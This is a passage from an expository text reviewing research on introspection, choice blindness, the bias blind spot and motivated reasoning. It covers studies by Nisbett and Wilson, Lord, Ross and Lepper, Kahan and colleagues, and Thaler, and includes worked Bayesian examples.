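Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own choices no better than an observer could. Suppose someone says that she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, she got this answer by asking herself why people generally enjoy parties, and perhaps checking that her worst enemies weren't there, rather than by looking inward and seeing what caused her enjoyment. An observer with the same general ideas about parties would give the same answer. A self-report therefore demonstrates introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

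Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on someone applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected their judgments. Observers, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much each detail would affect them. The researchers found the actual effects by comparing the judgments of readers who had seen a detail with those of readers who hadn't.

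| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers and observers were both very accurate about what had affected the readers' judgments of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Readers had almost no idea what had affected their other judgments and made much the same mistakes as the observers.

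This is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail, and a correlation of 0.14 across five pairs is compatible with almost any true relationship. When the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalyzed the data in 1978, they concluded that readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to treating agreement with observers as a sign that introspection is missing, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If I stub my toe and swear, a bystander and I will give the same explanation, even though only I can feel the pain. The paper also argues that some of Nisbett and Wilson's results may reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell people what the researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for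 this in some studies, and had conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study didn't test introspection at all, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and researchers have confused this process with its causes. A shopper could be right that she compared the knit of each pair and thought the last one finest, without knowing that its position had made it seem finer. This is a reasonable defense of introspection, but it wouldn't help the founder much, since she could describe every step of her reasoning correctly and still not know that a wish had influenced it.

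### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group's explanations were wrong, since any one shopper might have had some real reason for her choice. A Swedish team, Johansson, Hall and colleagues, found a way to show that an individual's explanation was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and on some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

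People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to 26% at most. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fit only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

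Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method, called choice blindness, as a way to continue the work Nisbett and Wilson began. Researchers have since used it with jam, tea, eyewitness testimony and, in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, investments and pensions.

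The swaps show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false. They don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false too. Johansson and colleagues mention this possibility because the two kinds of explanation look so similar, but a true explanation can look like a false one. The results also may not apply to more careful or important choices, since the participants had only seconds to look at two strangers and nothing depended on which one they preferred.

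### Whether the swap changes what people prefer

A person who explains a swapped choice might be misreporting a preference she still has. Or the swap might have changed her preference, in which case her reasons could honestly describe what she now likes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* by asking 40 people to choose again from the same pairs of faces. When there had been no swap, people chose the same face again 93% of the time, which shows that they weren't simply picking at random. After a swap, they chose their original face again only 57% of the time, and this fell to 44% when they hadn't noticed the swap.

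At least some preferences really did change, so a wish to be consistent with what they thought they had said can't fully explain why people chose the new face. At the end, they rated every face on a ten-point scale, one at a time and in random order. When there had been no swap, they rated the faces they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the ones they had rejected. After a swap, the difference was only 0.2 points. But because people gave their reasons before choosing again, the experiment can't show whether the preference had already changed when they explained it, or changed because they had explained it.

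Preferences about strangers' faces may be unusually easy to shift. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the veil of morality*, therefore had people fill in a paper survey about moral issues. A patch of glue on the clipboard pulled away some of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath, so that a person who had agreed with a principle now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of people missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. The group ran a second study during a Swedish election campaign and published it in 2013. People noticed no more than 22% of altered answers on political issues, and afterwards 48% were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions.

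Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such changes in attitude last. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with twelve policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read their answers aloud and say what they meant, while the other half also had to give reasons. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and corrected 48% of the altered answers in one experiment and 50% in the other.

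A few minutes later, everyone rated the policies again on paper. People who had accepted an altered answer and only read it aloud moved about 20 points toward it, and those who had also defended it moved about 30. A week later, these shifts had shrunk to about 10 and 20 points. Between 41% and 47% of the accepted altered answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original view, compared with 12% to 17% of unaltered answers.

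Those figures are too high as estimates of the trick's effect, because they leave out everyone who noticed it. People who accepted an altered answer had been less confident of their original view, so they may have been easier to move. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet chose which to alter at random. On that comparison, the effect was still large for a single false record of one's own opinion. The trick moved people about 12 or 13 points within minutes, and a week later the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

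The evidence that defending an answer adds to the change is weaker. The extra change appears among accepted answers in both experiments, but across all altered answers, defending and just reading aloud differed by only about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. People who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so those who still accepted them may have held weaker views to begin with. People who talked longer about an accepted answer didn't shift more. Unlike people told to argue an assigned side, these participants thought they were defending their own view.

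Strandberg and colleagues deny that their participants were irrational. If a tablet shows that you agreed with a policy ten minutes ago, that is normally good evidence that you agree with it. But people can lose track of their opinions even when nobody shows them false answers. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Goethals and Reckman had high school students discuss busing to integrate schools with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the researchers. Most of those who had favored busing ended up against it. They recalled, on average, having opposed it all along, even though they had been told that the researchers would check their memory against their earlier answers. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind. Someone who remembers always having held her present view won't notice that it changed, which is one of the best signs that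 something other than evidence may have influenced her.

### People who knew how they had chosen

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide the strongest evidence that people often do know how they choose. In five studies with 1,144 people in total, they asked some participants to choose between homes to rent or movies to watch, and others to work out how those participants had chosen. Each person choosing homes made 100 choices between two homes, described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered.

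The researchers worked out how much each attribute had really mattered by finding the decision weights that best fit her choices. In the standard model of such choices, a person values a home by multiplying its score on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, and adding up the results:

value = (weight on size × size) + (weight on kitchen × kitchen) + …

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her, and one that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.50, so she takes the bigger home. Many people use a shortcut instead, such as looking only at size or counting the attributes on which each home is better. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but Morris and colleagues found that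 only 40% of people did. The earlier researchers may therefore have marked people as wrong about weights they never used.

The average correlation between the weight a person reported giving each attribute and the actual weight was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding people who did this only lowered the correlations to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method, with between 35% and 47% correctly identifying which shortcuts they had and hadn't used. Guessing would give about 17%.

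The most important result comes from the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. These observers knew far more than those in the job-applicant study, who had seen nobody's choices. People may also have drawn on private knowledge, such as memories of homes they had hated. But people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, which suggests that such memories didn't help much.

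The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty guessed lowest. The experts were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their own method.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose between imaginary high schools and report how much weight they had given to attributes such as graduation rates and test scores. Across four studies, average correlations between reported and actual weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In about one choice in five, the reported and actual weights predicted different schools.

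Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with that person's nine actual ones. Someone could do fairly well on this measure just by knowing that most people care more about some attributes than others. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who claimed to care more about it really did, so general knowledge of this kind didn't help. They also had far fewer choices per person, only 14 in their first study. When they simulated people with perfect self-knowledge in that study, the average correlation was only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real people. Some of the gap between the two sets of results is therefore noise, but the people choosing schools still did much worse than the simulated ones.

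Questions about schools may also give people more reason to flatter themselves. The attributes in that first study included the share of minority students and the gap in test results between advantaged and disadvantaged students. Many people would like to think that they ignored the first and gave the second a lot of weight. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues had little to hide, since wanting a big kitchen isn't shameful. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know what influenced them.

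Their design also didn't test whether people notice less obvious influences, such as whether a home seemed nicer because it was on the right. The researchers printed every attribute in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected people to report obvious and plausible influences well, but no better than observers. To learn whether people can detect their own motives, researchers could use the same method on a choice with an embarrassing attribute, such as a job applicant's looks.

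### The bias blind spot

People seem to judge themselves differently from others when the influence is unflattering. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave Stanford students descriptions of common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. In another study, most of the students who had rated themselves better than average on various traits still said their ratings were objective after reading that people tend to overrate themselves in this way.

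Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in three experiments with 969 people in total. People rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, which is a large gap. They also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastination, but that gap was about a third as big. General vanity therefore explains some of the blind spot, but probably not all of it.

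Any one person who claims to be less biased than average could be right, but West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found no sign that intelligent people are right more often. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, they tested this with classic reasoning problems, such as those in which people ignore base rates. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. People who had no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so neither admitting to bias nor denying it is much evidence that a person reasons well.

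*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) offers a good explanation of why people think they are less biased than others. People judge other people's bias by their behavior, but look for their own bias by examining their thoughts. A founder who sees another owner explain away every bad month concludes that he is fooling himself, but when she does the same, she searches her thoughts, finds only reasons, and concludes that she is being fair. Telling people about unconscious influences on judgment made them stop claiming to be less biased than their peers. This changed what they said about themselves, which is easier than changing how they reason.

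### When to trust a self-report

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report what influenced them accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and there are few other plausible influences to confuse it with. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. They also expected professionals who had learned explicit rules, such as mechanics diagnosing a car, to describe their own judgments fairly well. Morris and colleagues' results fit these conditions, and suggest that people can know more about such choices than an observer could infer.

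Reports should also be better when people make them soon after choosing. Nisbett and Wilson thought that as the details fade, people fill the gaps with stock explanations. A founder who wants to know later why she signed a lease should therefore write down her reasons on the day. She will still miss any influence she doesn't notice at the time, but she won't be able to revise the list to suit the outcome.

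A person's confidence in an opinion is some indication of how firmly they hold it. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to correct an altered answer when they had been confident of the original. Confidence in an explanation seems to be a much weaker guide to whether the explanation is right. People explained choosing a face that had been swapped in as confidently as they explained their real choices, and in Morris and colleagues' studies, people who considered themselves introspective were no better than others at reporting how they had chosen.

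If the founder compared two shops this morning and says she chose the one with the lower rent, there is little reason to doubt her. But if she says that wanting a bakery hasn't affected how she reads her accounts, she is ruling out an influence she may never have noticed and would rather not find. A better test is to look at what she does with the accounts, such as whether she spends longer explaining a bad month than a good one, and her sister could do this about as well as she could.

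## Experiments on weighing welcome and unwelcome evidence

Researchers can watch how people handle evidence instead of relying on their explanations of their own reasoning. The usual method is to give the same study to people who will like its conclusion and people who won't, and compare how the two groups judge it. The groups reliably disagree, but it is much harder to show that the disagreement comes from what they want rather than what they already believed.

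### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from a survey of 151 Stanford students. Each student read about two studies, both invented by the researchers, of whether the death penalty deters murder. One found that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding.

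For each study, students first saw a card giving only the result. They then read how the study was done and what its critics said, and rated how convincing it was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty found the study that favored deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents found it 2.2 points less convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence for one's own view at face value while critically examining evidence against it.

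The students also reported how each study had changed their attitude to the death penalty. These are the average changes, with positive numbers meaning more in favor:

| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study favoring deterrence, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Study against deterrence, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Study favoring deterrence, with details and criticisms | +0.8 | −0.9 |
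| Study against deterrence, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |

At first, both groups moved toward whichever result they had just read. Once they knew the details, each group reported that even the unwelcome study had strengthened its original view. Across both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization.

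The details may have mattered because they gave students something to criticize. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Kunda's theory predicts this too, because a person who wants to reject a study still needs a respectable reason.

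### Whether people really moved apart

The experiment has two weaknesses, and both affect the claim about polarization more than the claim about biased assimilation. The first is that students reported their own change of attitude. To do that accurately, they had to remember what they used to think, and people are bad at this, like the students who forgot they had ever supported busing. Saying "that study only made me more certain" is also a way to express contempt for the study. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But the polarization mostly disappears when researchers compare attitudes measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization is real but infrequent.

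The second weakness is that all 48 students read mixed evidence, so there was no group to compare them with. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment online with updated materials and added the missing groups. They gave 118 people the original mixture of studies, and the results almost exactly matched the old ones, including the self-reported polarization. They gave others two studies in favor of deterrence, two against, or combinations that included inconclusive studies. The experiment had 686 participants in all, according to the pair's later *Errata*.

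But comparing these groups showed that reading two studies in favor of deterrence, rather than two against, made people on both sides believe in deterrence more, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the estimates for opponents were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Neither side moved away from the evidence. Guess and Coppock also found no such backlash in studies of the minimum wage and gun control, the second run within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando.

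People can therefore dislike a study, call it badly done and still move toward its conclusion. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), a book draft, describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul calling for a flat tax. Both groups moved toward Paul's position by half a point to a point on a seven-point scale, though they still disagreed with each other about the tax. Coppock thinks people confuse being annoyed by an argument with being unmoved by it.

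Defenders of the polarization claim reply that these topics don't matter enough to most people. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this by asking people which issue they cared about most and having the AI language model GPT-3 write arguments about it. People who read brief arguments for and against their own position didn't polarize, and a civil paragraph arguing against it made them slightly more moderate. People became more extreme only when the AI wrote a vitriolic attack on their position, and in only one of the two experiments that used such attacks did they also become more inclined to defend it. An insulting argument gives people a reason to hold their position more strongly that has little to do with how they weigh evidence. These results therefore give little support to Lord and colleagues' conclusion about polarization, which has held up much less well than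 biased assimilation.

### Motivated numeracy

If people judge unwelcome evidence badly because they reason poorly, those who reason well should do it less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this with a problem that is easy to get wrong. They told some people that researchers had tried out a skin cream on patients with a rash, and showed them a table like this one:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
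|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), so the cream seems to do harm. Most people instead see that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. For other people, the researchers swapped the column headings, which made the cream look helpful. Two more groups saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime went down or up in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

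Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. With the skin cream, people who scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers) did better, and politics made no difference. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. People whose side the data favored were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

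Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting the obvious answer when it is the one they want and working through the percentages when it isn't. This idea, called motivated numeracy, became famous because it suggests that education could make political disagreements worse. But the evidence for the extra polarization was not very precise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could easily have been 5.

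Later studies have mostly not found the motivated numeracy effect. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a way to reduce bias, although Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) studied how 746 people in Western Europe reasoned about immigration policy. They reported a motivated numeracy effect but found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarized. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

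The claim that skill with numbers makes people more partisan is therefore doubtful. But if skill and bias are unrelated, skill doesn't protect people from bias either. The founder can't assume she reads her accounts fairly just because she is good at reading them.

### The Bayesian objection

The main objection to these experiments is that people who reject unwelcome studies are often judging them partly by how plausible their conclusions are, which even a person with no wishes would do. Someone whose living-room thermometer reads 60°C should conclude that it is broken, whatever temperature they would prefer.

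Suppose that Ruth is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks half of the studies on the subject are sound and give the right answer nine times in ten, and the other half are worthless and give either answer equally often. She then reads a study that finds no deterrence. By her lights, a sound study had only an 18% chance of finding this:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

A worthless study had a 50% chance of disagreeing with her. Under Bayesian updating, she should therefore lower her credence that the study is sound from 50% to about 26%. If the study had agreed with her, she should have raised it to about 62%. Tom, who is 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, should rate the same two studies the other way round. An observer would see biased assimilation in both people, but neither has made a mistake.

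Ruth should still move toward the unwelcome result. Allowing for both kinds of study, a finding of no deterrence had a 30% chance if she is right and a 70% chance if she is wrong, so her credence should fall from 90% to about 79%. A second study with the opposite result should bring it back to 90%. Guess and Coppock observed something close to this, since people rated the unwelcome studies as poor but still moved toward their findings.

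Two Bayesians can also move apart if they trust sources to different degrees. Suppose now Ruth is 60% sure of deterrence and Tom is 40% sure. A study of neighboring states finds deterrence, and a study of murder rates before and after a change in the law finds none. Ruth thinks the first method gives the right answer 80% of the time and the second 60%, while Tom thinks the reverse. A source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of whatever it supports by 4, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5.

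Ruth: 1.5 × 4 ÷ 1.5 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%

Tom: 0.67 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4, which is 20%

People who begin 20 points apart can end up 60 points apart after reading the same two studies. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that the polarization in the 1979 experiment is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence. The theory assumes that some people have extra information that affects how they interpret what they read.

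A preference for one method can't explain the 1979 results, because Lord and colleagues swapped the methods between the two studies. If supporters of the death penalty had simply trusted comparisons of neighboring states, half of them would have found the unwelcome study more convincing. Benoît and Dubra's defense works only if supporters had information that casts doubt on findings against deterrence, whichever method produced them. They may have had it, since people who have argued about the death penalty for years have heard many objections to the other side's research.

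Coppock thinks this flexibility is a problem for the Bayesian account. Bayes' rule restricts how people combine their beliefs but not which beliefs they start with. Imagine a climate skeptic who gives global warming a 1% chance of being real. He thinks scientists would report warming 99% of the time if it were real and 98% of the time if it weren't. When he reads a report of warming, he should raise his credence from 1% to 1.01%. He has followed the rule perfectly, but nobody would call him a model of good reasoning. Any change of belief is consistent with some set of starting assumptions, so an experiment that measures only changes can't show that people aren't Bayesian. If we also assume that nobody treats evidence for a claim as evidence against it, then groups that updated in the wrong direction would refute the theory, but Coppock's experiments didn't find any.

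### Why the usual experiments can't identify a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made a related criticism of research on political bias in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). In a study like the one on gun bans, researchers can randomly assign which table people see, but not whether they are Democrats or Republicans. The two groups differ in what they want to be true and in what they already believe about guns, so either difference could explain why they read a table differently.

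In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, people with average political views were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that a gun ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum already doubted that such bans work. If so, prior beliefs alone can have an effect as large as the partisan gap among less numerate people.

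People were asked only what the data in the table showed, so their views on guns shouldn't have affected their answers. But those views could reasonably have affected how carefully they checked their answers. If a restaurant bill is much higher than you expected, it makes sense to add it up again, even if someone else is paying.

In a 2021 paper, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two explanations by measuring what people already believed and adjusting for it statistically. In three studies, political identity still affected how people judged evidence, which is some evidence for political motives. More sophisticated thinkers didn't show a stronger effect of identity, but they did tend to show a stronger effect of prior beliefs. That could explain the original pattern in motivated numeracy, if numerate people are better at noticing that a result conflicts with what they know.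 The adjustment depends on how well prior beliefs are measured, and a few survey questions can't capture everything a person thinks about gun control.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that reasonable people's beliefs can drift in a direction they could have predicted, because some evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you see a string of letters with gaps that can be completed to make a word, such as P_A_ET, or one that can't. If you find a word, you know there is one, but if you don't, either there is no word or you missed it.

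Suppose 50 of 100 strings contain a word, and you find it in half of those 50. Of the 75 strings where you find nothing, 25 contain a word you missed, so your credence that such a string contains a word should be 33%. But it's hard to know how strongly finding nothing counts as evidence against a word, so you might drop only to 45%. Your average credence across all 100 strings would then be about 59%, although only 50 contain a word. You would still be more accurate than if you had stayed at 50% without looking, since your average squared error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.18.

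Looking for flaws in a study is similar. A flaw is obvious once you have found it, but failing to find one leaves you unsure whether there is one. Someone who searches only unwelcome studies for flaws will therefore judge them too harshly on average, even if each search improves their judgment. Dorst adds that it makes sense to search where you expect to find flaws, which is usually in studies you disagree with. This explains well how a conscientious person can become one-sided, but it is less convincing as a defense of staying that way, because someone who knows about the effect can allow for it.

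The Bayesian objection also concerns only one step of a person's reasoning. If the founder is 90% sure her bakery will survive, she may be right to distrust a pessimistic report about it. But if hope produced the 90%, her distrust also depends on hope. Experiments that adjust for prior beliefs remove any effect motives had on those beliefs, so they probably understate how much motives matter over a lifetime.

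### Giving people a wish at random

Experimenters can get around the objection by giving people a wish they didn't have before. In an experiment reported in 2011, Guy Mayraz asked people to predict the price of wheat from charts of past prices. He randomly made some of them "farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, and others "bakers", who would earn more if it was low. The two groups had the same information and, on average, the same prior beliefs. Yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain.

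Some experiments of this kind have found no wishful thinking. Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reviews several in which people knew exactly how reliable their information was. In a 2021 experiment, Kai Barron paid people more if one outcome was true. They still updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and showed no sign of favoring good news. Charness and Dave (2017) even found that people who preferred one outcome came closer to Bayes' rule overall.

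Qiao's own experiment tested whether people are more easily biased when there are two explanations of the same evidence. The computer secretly picked one of two carts, and one of two urns on it, called X and Y. The participants saw the color of one ball from the chosen urn and reported how likely it was to have come from an urn labeled X. For example, each urn might hold ten balls, with this many purple ones:

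| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 8 | 3 |
| Cart B | 3 | 9 |

Suppose the ball is purple. If it came from cart A, the chance that the urn was X is 8 in 11, or 73%. If it came from cart B, the chance is 3 in 12, or 25%. A Bayesian considers both carts and arrives at 11 in 23, or 48%. But some people pick the cart that fits best. Cart B has 12 purple balls and cart A has 11, so they choose cart B and answer 25%. A slight preference for X could lead such a person to choose cart A instead and answer 73%.

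Participants did one set of problems in which they earned the same amount whichever urn it was, and another in which they earned more if it was urn X. Qiao classified the participants by their answers to the first set. More than 60% were mostly Bayesian, about 17% picked the explanation that fit best, and the rest barely changed their beliefs. Wanting the urn to be X raised people's credence in X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.4 points among those who picked one explanation and 0.5 points among the Bayesians.

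The results suggest that a wish has more influence on people who commit to a single story about what they have seen. The evidence that they switch stories is weaker. If they do, a wish should have more effect when the two carts fit what they have seen almost equally well. The effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. Participants also had little reason to care about an urn beyond a small payment. It matters much more to the founder whether a bad month was due to poor weather or to customers leaving.

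### News that carries no information about its own truth

People's political wishes are stronger than any wish a laboratory can create, but researchers can't assign them at random. The economist Michael Thaler worked around this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). Thaler asked people factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change, and had them give a median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then received a message that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and people had to estimate the chance that it came from the accurate one.

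Suppose that the two sources are equally likely, and a message states that the answer is above your guess. The accurate source sends this message if the answer really is above, and the inaccurate source sends it if the answer is below. The chance that the message is true is therefore just the chance that you already gave to the answer being above your guess:

(½ × chance above) ÷ (½ × chance above + ½ × chance below) = chance above

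If the guess was your median, that chance is 50%, so the message is no evidence about which source sent it. This holds whatever you believed beforehand. A staunch Republican and a staunch Democrat will make very different guesses, but each should assign 50% to every message.

In Thaler's experiment, people trusted messages more when the messages favored their political party or flattered their own performance. A Bayesian's distrust of surprising claims cannot explain either result, because Thaler based each message on the person's own beliefs so that it would be no more surprising than its opposite.

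The design relies on people giving their true median. Someone who thought the answer had a 60% chance of being above her guess should give a message saying so a 60% chance of being true. So if people tend to shade their guesses away from their party's side, perhaps to seem fair, they could appear biased when they aren't. It's hard to see why they would do this consistently across so many topics, especially when accurate guesses earn money. Thaler's experiment is probably the best evidence that political wishes directly affect how people judge information.

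### Good and bad news about oneself

Most people would like to be clever and attractive, so several economists have studied how people respond to news about whether they are. The experimenters ask people how likely they think they are to rank highly, give them feedback of known reliability, and then calculate what each person's new credence should be. The calculation already includes each person's prior beliefs, so those beliefs can't justify ignoring the feedback.

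In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao ranked people on an IQ test and on their looks, as rated by other participants. They then told each person whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of their group. People updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes after good news, but after bad news their updates were much less predictable and took little account of the strength of the evidence. After bad news, they also became reluctant to learn their true rank. When people were ranked on something meaningless, good and bad news had similar effects.

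Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave students a signal of whether they had scored in the top half on an IQ quiz, which was right 75% of the time. A student who saw a 50% chance of being in the top half should have raised that estimate to 75% after a good signal or lowered it to 25% after a bad one. *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022) reports that students adjusted their estimates too little in both directions, and less after bad news than after good news.

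Alexander Coutts's *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019) compared how people responded to news about their own abilities, news about money they might win, and news they had no reason to care about. Their updating was lopsided in much the same way in all three cases. Lopsided updating alone therefore doesn't show that people's wishes influenced their beliefs, because they may treat two kinds of signal differently for reasons unrelated to what they want.

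Qiao describes the evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding no difference and others finding that people respond more to bad news. Some of the disagreement may come from whether people expected to learn the truth soon. In a 2022 experiment by Christoph Drobner, people gave more weight to good news when they didn't expect to learn the truth right away, but weighed good and bad news equally when they did. Bénabou and Tirole's theory could explain this, since people gain little from a flattering belief that will soon be corrected.

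Experiments disagree about whether vague evidence makes people more wishful. Several, including Mayraz's and the dot-tracking studies by Sloman and colleagues, suggest that it does. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found this too, but only when people faced losses. In Hu and Papadokonstantaki's (2025) experiment, however, people favored good news about themselves most when they knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous. Writing down exact targets is still sensible for the founder, but these results give less reason to expect that precise feedback alone will prevent wishful thinking.

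### Forgetting bad feedback

Most of these experiments measure people's beliefs within minutes of the news, when it is hardest to ignore. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann gave students an intelligence test and feedback on how they had done compared with others in their group. Some reported their beliefs about their rank straight away and others about a month later.

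Good and bad news both changed students' beliefs immediately after the feedback. A month later, the good news still affected their beliefs, but the effect of the bad news had largely faded. Students who had received bad news also remembered it less accurately. This could explain why experiments that measure beliefs immediately often find little bias.

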